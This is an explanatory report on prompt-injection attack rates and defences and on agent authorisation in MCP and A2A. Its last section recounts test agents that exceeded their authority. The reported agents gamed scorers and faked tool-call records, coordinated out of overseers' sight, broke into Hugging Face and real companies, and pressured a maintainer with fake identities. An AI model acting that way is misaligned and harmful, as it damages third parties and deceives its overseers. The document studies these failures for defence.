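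Attack success rates for the same model may also differ widely between jobs. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated programs on a screen without added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

If each attempt had the same independent chance q of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

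1 − (1 − q)^n

For Claude Opus 5, a q of 0.2% gives about 3% over 15 attempts, slightly above the reported 2.0%. The formula fits worse over longer series. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for that older model of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. As with repeated runs of a task, the attempts are probably not independent, because the model resists some attacks almost every time and is weak against others.

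An attacker can also try many targets. If someone sends the same email to 10,000 agents and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, 20 agents will be compromised on average, even if the outcomes are not independent. Each firm has to resist every attempt because the attacker needs only one success against a valuable target.

*The Economist* suggested that AI developers should borrow from Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, objects that this approach does not suit security, because faults in iron occur by chance, while an attacker searches for the 1% of cases in which a defence fails.

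Some recent tests found no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models in the automatic mode of its coding agent, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But they covered only 72 scenarios, so by the same reasoning the models could be vulnerable in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

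Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any automatic check could catch a malicious software package presented as a normal step in running a project's tests. PromptArmor, another security vendor, claims that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeeded against leading models from every provider in realistic office work. It also claims that *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% figure.

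### What the defences cost

**Model training** has measurably reduced successful attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, although other changes between the models may have contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play to find a model's weaknesses before release. A model that performs well against one attacker may still fail against another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's August results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks through chat, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content.

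Training can also make a model too suspicious. If a customer writes "Please send future invoices to our new address", the manager may want the agent to comply, but a cautious model could ignore the request. The model has to decide which requests in outside content serve the principal's goal, and no training method makes that decision reliable.

**Filters** inspect content before the model reads it or check the action it proposes. Microsoft also uses spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the prompt, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards around Claude Opus 4.5 cut the success rate of attacks in its browser tests from 8.0% to 1.4%. Safeguards help less against persistent attackers. In the screen-based test of Opus 4.6, they lowered the rate of success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to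 57.1%.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. The filter would produce about 100 false alarms for each real attack, and somebody would have to check them or let the agent miss harmless emails.

**Sandboxing** an agent's code can limit the damage after an attack has misled the model, but the attack can still use any connection the sandbox allows. In January 2026, PromptArmor found a gap in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Its sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's service, so a misled agent could upload the user's files to an attacker's account there. A stricter list of permitted addresses closes such gaps, but it also prevents the agent from opening an unfamiliar supplier's website or installing software it needs.

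**Separating the plan from the data** is a more fundamental change. In CaMeL, a 2025 design, one model plans from the user's request alone, and another, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted content. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. Suppose the manager asks the agent to email her team the time of Thursday's meeting. The plan fixes the recipients before any model reads the invitation, so a planted instruction cannot add a stranger, though it can still make the second model report the wrong time. Microsoft's FIDES similarly has software enforce rules about where data may flow, without relying on a model's judgement.

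This approach suits jobs whose steps the agent can plan in advance. If the manager says "Do whatever this customer asks", the plan depends on the email, so the system must refuse, ask the manager, or give untrusted text some control. Someone must also write the rules on where data may go. Willison considers CaMeL promising but points out that such designs are for developers and do not help users who combine tools themselves.

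Users and administrators can instead **limit which tools they combine**. Willison argues that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by restricting outgoing network requests. It does not stop planted text from distorting an answer. OpenAI's head of security says it sacrifices some functions and is not meant for everyone.

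Small exceptions to a safeguard can let an attacker extract private data. Anthropic's web-reading tool for Claude blocked addresses that the model had composed itself, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer through the agent's choice of links. Anthropic fixed this by removing the tool's ability to follow such links, which also makes it less useful for browsing.

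The firm could let its invoice agent read outside email but send letters only to addresses already in the customer records. This would stop a stranger from receiving the customer list, but not an attacker who is already a customer. Splitting the work between a reading agent and a sending agent doesn't help if the first can pass free text to the second, because that text can contain a planted instruction. The split is safer if the reading agent can return only an invoice number and a choice from a fixed list, such as "paid" or "disputed", and software checks both before the sending agent acts. However, the sending agent would not see a customer's explanation of why a bill was wrong.

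## Whose authority does a delegated agent act on, and who answers for it?

A misled agent can do only what its permissions allow, so the possible damage depends on who granted those permissions and what they cover. Permissions are harder to control when a job passes through several companies. Suppose a traveller tells a travel company's AI agent to book a flight to Lisbon on 12 March for no more than €400. That agent uses A2A to pass the purchase to another company's booking agent, which uses MCP to charge her card through a payment service.

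| Question | In this chain |
|---|---|
| Authentication: who is calling? | The payment service checks that the request comes from the booking company's agent |
| Authorisation: what may the caller do? | The payment service checks that the agent may charge this card up to €400 |
| Accountability: who answers for the result? | If the ticket is for 12 May, somebody has to explain the mistake and bear the cost |

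A login can succeed without the traveller having agreed to the charge. Even if she allowed the agent to spend €400, who pays for a ticket on the wrong date is a separate question.

### How a person gives an agent access through MCP

MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. An authorisation server checks the user and issues an access token, a string that the application presents with each request. Suppose the traveller connects her payment account to the travel agent, and the payment service has an MCP server. The process in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) works like this:

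1. The travel agent's client sends a request without a token. The payment service refuses it and replies with the address of a metadata file. It should also list the permissions the client needs, which OAuth calls scopes.
2. The client reads the file to find the authorisation server for this service. It then reads that server's own metadata and records the server's identifier, called the issuer.
3. The client obtains or selects an ID by which the authorisation server will know it.
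4. The client opens a login page in the traveller's browser. The request includes the scopes, the payment service's address and a value derived from a new secret.
5. The traveller logs in and approves the request. The authorisation server sends a code back to the client through her browser.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token and sends the secret to prove that it started the process. A thief who intercepted only the code could not use it.
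7. The client attaches the token to every request. The payment service must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this service.

If the token's scopes are too narrow for a later request, the payment service should list what is missing. The client can then request a new token that covers the old and new permissions. This keeps earlier functions working, but over a long job the token can accumulate permissions that the current step doesn't need.

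Authorisation is optional in MCP, and this process applies only to servers that the client reaches over HTTP.

### What changed in July 2026

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorisation changes, all of which apply established OAuth practice. The changes matter because one agent may connect to many servers, each with its own authorisation server.

**Issuer validation** prevents a client from sending a code to the wrong authorisation server. Suppose the travel agent also connects to a hotel server run by a thief. The thief's authorisation server redirects the traveller's browser to the payment service's genuine login page, and she approves the request. Without this check, the client sends the code and the secret to the thief's server, because it recorded that server as the issuer, and the thief can exchange them for a token. Under the new rules, the genuine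 authorisation server should include its identifier in the reply, and the client must compare it with the issuer it recorded. Here the two differ, so the client would reject the code. The protection is incomplete, because a client may proceed if the authorisation server neither includes its identifier nor advertises that it does. A future version of Model Context Protocol is expected to make the identifier compulsory.

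**Credentials bound to their issuer** address a similar risk. A client may receive its own credentials when it registers with an authorisation server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the client to store them under the issuer's identifier and forbids it from using them with any other authorisation server. Otherwise, a compromised payment server could name a new authorisation server and collect the credentials that the old one issued to the client.

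**Client metadata documents** let a client identify itself to an authorisation server it has never dealt with. The travel company publishes a file at a web address, and that address becomes the client's ID:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://travel.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Travel Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://travel.example/callback"]
}
```

The authorisation server fetches the client's metadata file, checks that `client_id` matches the file's address, and sends codes only to an address listed in `redirect_uris`. Under the older method, now deprecated, each copy of an application typically registered separately, so an administrator could see hundreds or thousands of records for one application, according to Model Context Protocol. The new file links the client to a web domain but does not show that the client is trustworthy, since a thief can publish a valid file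 with a reassuring name. Parecki and Smith (2026) published a new version of the underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, in July 2026, when it was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

**Enterprise-managed authorisation** is an optional extension. Carleton's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced it as stable on 18 June, shortly before the new specification. It suits a traveller who books through her employer. The employer's identity provider, which manages staff logins, decides which MCP servers she may use. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes two exchanges after she logs in. First, the client trades proof of her login for a signed grant, which the identity provider issues only if company policy allows it. The client then trades the grant for an access token from the MCP server's authorisation server,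 so she need not approve each server separately.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and the Model Context Protocol project lists Claude and Visual Studio Code among the early clients. The project claims that an employer can revoke access immediately, but its description of the process includes no step in which the MCP server checks with the identity provider about a token it has already accepted. An existing token might therefore keep working until it expires, unless the server has another way to check.

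### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else's purpose. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this can happen when an MCP server stands between clients and another service.

Suppose the booking company runs an MCP server that forwards requests to the payment service. The server uses a single client ID with the payment service, whichever program sent the request. When the traveller first approves access, the payment service stores a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again.

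A thief registers a program with the booking company's server, gives the thief's own website as the return address, and sends the traveller a link. When she clicks it, the payment service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, because it knows the booking company's server. That server then sends the thief's website a code that the thief can exchange for a token to act as the traveller.

To prevent this, the booking company's server must itself ask the user for approval before it contacts the payment service. The approval page must name the program, list the permissions and show the return address, and the server must store her decision separately for each program. An agent misled by prompt injection is also a confused deputy, because it uses its principal's permissions to serve an attacker.

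### Why the travel agent should not forward the traveller's token

Suppose the traveller's token allows its holder to read her past payments and charge any amount for 30 days. If the travel agent forwards the token to the booking agent, the booking agent can do both, although it only needs to buy one ticket. Anyone who steals the token from the booking company can do the same. The payment service's log may attribute the booking agent's charge to the travel agent, and the traveller cannot revoke the booking agent's access without also revoking the travel agent's.

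MCP forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for another service or passing them on. That rule would not stop the payment service from accepting this token, because its authorisation server issued the token for that service. The check confirms which service a token is for, but not who is presenting it, and an ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it.

A safer method is token exchange. The travel agent gives its token to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower one for the booking agent. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) includes an illustration of what such a token could contain. Adapted to this chain, it might look like this:

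```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.pay.example",
  "sub": "traveller@example.com",
  "aud": "https://mcp.pay.example",
  "exp": 1796472900,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I" },
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
  },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "task-712" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "agentic_task",
      "actions": ["charge"],
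      "maximum": { "amount": "400.00", "currency": "EUR" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the traveller, and `act` lists the agents that act for her, starting with the current one. `aud` names the only service that should accept the token, and `exp` gives its expiry time. `cnf` identifies a cryptographic key that the booking agent must prove it holds.

| | Forwarded token | Exchanged token |
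|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read past payments and charge any amount | Charge up to €400 |
| Lifetime | 30 days | For example, 15 minutes |
| Who can use it | Anyone with a copy | The holder of the booking agent's key |
| Agents it identifies | At most the travel agent | Both agents, in order |

The narrower token still leaves some risks. The booking agent could charge €400 twice unless the payment service limits the token to one payment. It could also buy a €390 ticket for the wrong day. AGNTCY points out that the traveller's objective is ordinary prose, so the payment service cannot check a charge against it. Payment mandates can record some other limits, such as which merchant the agent may use.

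This example shows a possible design, but AGNTCY's own identity service doesn't issue such tokens. Token exchange works only if the authorisation server supports it and can identify the agents in the chain.

### What MCP still lacks for unattended agents

Suppose the traveller asks her agent to watch fares overnight and buy when the price drops. If that happens at 3 a.m., nobody will be there to approve a login page. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap, updated on 16 November 2026, MCP authorisation assumes that a person with a browser is present to give consent. Existing servers therefore rely on API keys that somebody pastes into the software, or on long-lived refresh tokens, which a client uses to obtain new access tokens. These make it easy for an agent to work unattended, but a thief who obtained them could use them too.

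MCP also has no standard way for an agent to start a sub-agent with less authority. If the travel agent starts one sub-agent to compare fares and another to pay, the first should not be able to use the card. A developer can build this separation, but a payment service run by another company may not recognise it.

The project has three main plans:

- Finish a specification for Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a key so that a stolen copy is useless without that key.
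- Let a cloud platform vouch for the identity of an agent running on it, so that the agent does not need a stored password.
- Define how agents use token exchange and the signed grants from enterprise-managed authorisation when they act for a user.

The working group for agent identity was still forming in November. The project has postponed its next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027 and describes the roadmap as current thinking, without firm commitments. It may later consider a way to prove that a person is present, which would help a payment service tell the traveller's approval from her agent's.

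Long-running jobs may have another gap. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust*, published by Mindgard, which sells AI security services, claims that the Tasks extension does not require servers to check who is asking about a task. If so, a server could comply with the extension and still show the traveller's booking to anyone who has its `taskId`. The server's author can still add a check that the requester owns the task.

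### What A2A specifies and what it leaves open

A2A does not include the user's or client's identity in the message itself. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software company API7, explains that the protocol relies on ordinary web logins to establish identity. The booking agent may therefore be able to identify the company that sent the job but not the traveller who authorised it, unless the credentials also identify her.

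| A2A specifies | Implementers decide |
|---|---|
| Agents must check authorisation for every operation | What rules the check applies |
| An agent can pause a task to request authorisation, and its client can pass the request up the chain | What an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it |
| An Agent Card can list the permissions each skill requires | How a request identifies the skill it needs |
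| Extensions can add data to tasks and messages | What that data means for authorisation |

If the only available flight costs €450, the booking agent can pause and ask for more authority. The travel agent pauses its own task and asks the traveller. She agrees, but A2A does not define whether her answer allows one charge of €450 or raises the limit for the rest of the job. According to AGNTCY, A2A's working draft warns agents not to assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task. The implementer, the credential issuer or an extension has to define what the approval covers.

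AGNTCY also finds that an A2A message has no field for the operation it requests. An MCP call names a tool, such as `charge_card`, which security software can compare with a list of permitted tools. An A2A message might instead contain the sentence "Get her to Lisbon on the 12th", and the booking agent has to infer which action to take. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the travel agent declares the operation in a separate field. The declaration could only reduce the travel agent's existing permissions, because otherwise the agent could use it to claim authority the traveller never gave. The booking agent would also have to check that the work it does matches the declaration.

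### Do the gaps belong in a protocol?

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examines whether protocols can support groups of agents that make decisions together. It derives six requirements from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and standards and laws for companies. It then rates each requirement as supported, partial or absent in five protocols, based on their specifications as of June 2026. The fifth protocol, ERC-8004, is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

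| Requirement | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: who may join or must leave | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Deliberation: structured argument | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Preserving dissent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Escalation to a person | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
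| Audit: a record that can reconstruct a decision | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

The five protocols score 6 out of a possible 60, with two points given for full support and one for partial support. Kang and Diponegoro conclude that governance is a missing layer above the protocols.

The low score partly reflects the choice of requirements, because MCP and A2A are meant to carry requests and the travel chain can work without a vote. The ratings also involve judgement. A2A lets an agent pass an authorisation request up the chain to a person. This meets part of the escalation requirement, so "partial" would be a fairer rating. MCP's "partial" rating for audit is based in part on sessions, which the July version removed. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that specifications change quickly and that developers can build governance on top of them.

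One way to decide where a missing capability belongs is to ask whether two companies could each provide it separately. If not, they need a shared format.

| Requirement | What companies need to share | What each company or group can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | A signal that pauses the job and carries the request to a person | When to escalate, and to whom |
| Audit | An ID for the whole job and records that others can verify | What to keep, and who may read it |
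| Membership | Proof of membership that outsiders can check | Who may join |
| Deliberation, voting and dissent | A format for arguments and votes, if several companies decide together | The rules of debate and the majority needed |

By this test, escalation and audit need some support in a protocol or a widely adopted extension. If the booking company and the payment service use unrelated record numbers, the travel company cannot easily trace a charge through both. Voting mostly belongs in the application. If one company uses five agents to choose a flight, its own software can count their votes and record any disagreement.

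Kang and Diponegoro accept that all six capabilities could be A2A extensions. They found no such extensions, which may mean that nobody has got round to building them or that few companies want them. Their requirements also leave out passing on a limited part of someone's authority, which matters most in the travel chain.

### InterSAGE as a trust layer alongside the protocols

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a common trust layer that MCP, A2A and other protocols could build on. It has four parts:

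- **Identity:** a signed card links an agent to its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs.
- **Discovery:** signed credentials replace an agent's own description of its skills and tools.
- **Trust negotiation:** agents verify each other, and each step in a delegation can keep or reduce permissions but cannot add any.
- **Accountability:** each agent signs a record of its actions, in a form that reveals later changes.

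The rule for delegation is simple to state. If S₁ is the set of permissions the traveller gives the travel agent, S₂ the set that agent gives the booking agent, and S₃ the set used for the payment, then

S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ S₃

If S₁ allows a search and a purchase of up to €400, the booking agent cannot obtain permission to spend €900, even if someone at the booking company misconfigures its software. Only the traveller could raise the limit. The rule does not prevent a bad purchase within the limit.

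After a mistake, the identity card would also show who developed the agent and which version of its code was running, whereas an OAuth client ID may identify only the booking company's application. But the signed record of the agent's action is only as reliable as the protection of the signing key, and it doesn't establish who should pay for the mistake.

Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications. They present the combination as new but acknowledge that earlier projects anticipated each part. The design covers delegation and audit but not voting or deliberation, so it would fill only some of the gaps that Kang and Diponegoro identified.

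Other groups propose different layers. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a network in which a central service in each trust domain accepts agents' identities, under governance decisions recorded on a blockchain. InterSAGE avoids a shared ledger. If the booking company adopted one system and the payment service the other, somebody would have to connect the two systems, and common protocols were meant to solve that kind of integration problem.

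### Who answers in law and policy?

An AI agent cannot pay a fine or compensate anyone, so responsibility has to fall on people and organisations. The EU AI Act, which is binding law, assigns duties according to what each organisation does.

| Role | In the travel chain | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that made the language model | Document the model and tell system builders what it can and cannot do; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks |
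| Provider of an AI system | A company that offers an agent under its own name | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; for high-risk systems, also manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses an AI system in its work | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its use |

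The booking company is both provider and deployer if it builds and runs its own agent. The traveller is neither when she uses the travel agent for a private trip.

Most of the detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Ordinary flight booking is not classed as high-risk. The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which now start to apply in December 2027. A deployer can take on a provider's duties, for example by changing an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

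The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with the suppliers of many components. This requirement is easier to apply when a company chooses its suppliers in advance than when an agent finds another agent through its Agent Card and delegates work to it minutes later.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it, make named people accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. For the travel company, this would mean agreeing with the booking company in advance on who handles errors. The framework is voluntary, but Singapore's ordinary laws still apply to companies that use agents.

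The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month it asked for comments on a proposed project to apply existing identity and authorisation standards, including OAuth, to agents. NIST's standards and guidance are generally voluntary, but a contract or another law can make them compulsory.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 |
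|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models and for telling people they are dealing with AI | Binding |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Adopted, but not yet applicable |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary |
| NIST's work on agent standards | Voluntary and still developing |
| MCP and A2A specifications | Technical standards without legal force of their own |

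None of these instruments directly determines who must refund the ticket for 12 May. The traveller would usually claim a refund first from the travel company, under their contract and consumer law, and the travel company might then claim the money from the booking company. The token in the example would show who acted for her and how much they could spend, but it doesn't contain the travel date. To find out which agent made the mistake, the companies would have to compare her original request with the message the travel agent sent.

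## What have agents done beyond what they were authorised to do?

An agent can exceed its authority even when no attacker has misled it. Between April and July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, they broke into companies' systems.

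### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts of the attack on it are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both dated 26 August.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws. Each agent received a target program with a specified flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The instructions ruled out every other method. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, and did not intend them to contact one another. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work. It also left out the system prompt and automatic reviewer that it uses in its products.

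Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of tasks the specified flaw cannot be used to retrieve the flag, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model at OpenAI.

The agents could install software from a shared internal package repository. On 8 July, some agents that were stuck began leaving messages for each other in the repository's folder names. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

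Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags for a perfect score, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent obtained its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would examine their transcripts, so hundreds of them worked on ways to make a false solution look genuine.

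On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next day, agents extracted a Hugging Face server's own credentials and then ran commands on it. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

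Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, when agents running on another unreleased model used material left in the repository to regain administrator access. It connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the company. OpenAI had received several earlier signs:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the repository asking other agents for it.
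- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the repository. Around that time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the repository as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After the agents' traffic had made the repository unavailable, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the repository and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

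The rebuild erased the agents' messages and closed the flaw they had used, but agents soon found another in the same software. The research model had also been in training while the earlier board existed, so deleting the messages could not remove anything it had learned from using them.

### What the agents were after

METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. About 60 were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or records, although METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. OpenAI's report, however, describes the agents as looking for solutions online. If METR is right, removing answer keys from Hugging Face would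 not have removed the agents' main motive.

Some agents ran experiments to get results that might help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own task, so an agent's own score doesn't fully explain its behaviour. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and METR notes that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions.

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found one agent that refused to take part and a few that held back from particular steps. No agent alerted a person, and only three to six considered it.

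Agents also faked the record of at least one tool call in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. The fakes it found were small tests, intended to fool the automated scorer, but METR can't rule out that it missed better ones.

METR's investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They did not catch it lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

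### Did the agents use a standard protocol?

Neither account describes any role for MCP or A2A in the attack. The agents communicated mainly through the package repository and occasionally through outside services. They then improvised some of the functions that A2A provides, including addressed messages, file transfer and ways to assign work. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. Like the signature on an Agent Card, these signatures could link a message to a key but did not give the sender authority to order an attack.

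Permission checks in MCP or A2A would not have covered messages hidden in folder names. A firm that wants to isolate its agents from each other therefore has to consider every shared service they can write to, including one meant only for installing software.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI made the attack public on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

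Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where Claude could look. But the internet was available, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring it uses in its products, though the models still had their safety training.

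| Model | What it did | Known harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional company's name | Extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package on a public registry | The package ran on 15 systems, and Claude used one security company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated |
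| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to the application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It contacted the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed the break-in.

### AISI's 122 runs

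AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in which agents had to solve a security challenge. The institute deliberately gave them internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

AISI ran the test 122 times across several models. Cyber Daily reports that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. That split is hard to interpret without the number of runs for each model.

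*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, began an investigation within an hour and ended the tests. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts began on 25 July, failed and caused no known real-world harm.

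### What the developers paused

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything running on the research model's family, though it found one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It now decides separately which other work may resume and under what restrictions.

These measures went further than the two-day interruption in early July, when OpenAI addressed a software flaw but not the behaviour of the agents that exploited it.

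Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), says the incidents also led to a temporary halt in AI training, but does not say which training was halted or for how long.

### Why did the agents go too far?

The agents' pursuit of a score explains much of the Hugging Face attack. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The effects of unsolved tasks and longer reasoning are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task keeps working and has more time to find the board.

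**Misunderstanding of scope** fits Anthropic's incidents better. Claude had a false description of its environment and, at least at first, treated real systems as part of the exercise. But Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7 is inconsistent. Anthropic reports in one place that the model explained the real company away as part of the exercise in two of the four runs, and elsewhere gives this as the reason for every run that continued. If the first version is right, misunderstanding may not explain the other two runs.

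In the transcripts it examined, METR found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) earlier suggestion, made in July, that OpenAI's models, too, may not have considered their work cheating.

**Faulty set-up** made some of these incidents possible. OpenAI assigned impossible tasks and let supposedly isolated agents write to a shared service, while Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. That fairly describes how Claude reached the internet, but the set-up did not force Opus 4.7 to continue after it recognised a real company. Anthropic also accepts that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its package fell short of ideal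 behaviour, whatever the model believed about its environment. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, so a broken sandbox can't explain its cases, though unclear instructions may have contributed.

**Tendencies formed in training** could explain why agents took these opportunities. OpenAI's models learn partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results and makes the behaviour behind them more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library it could not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that probing outside permitted limits became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases rose sharply.

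This is good evidence that training encouraged the behaviour, though OpenAI did not compare the model with one trained without the faulty rewards. Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. This also suggests that models have different dispositions, but the three models faced different scenarios.

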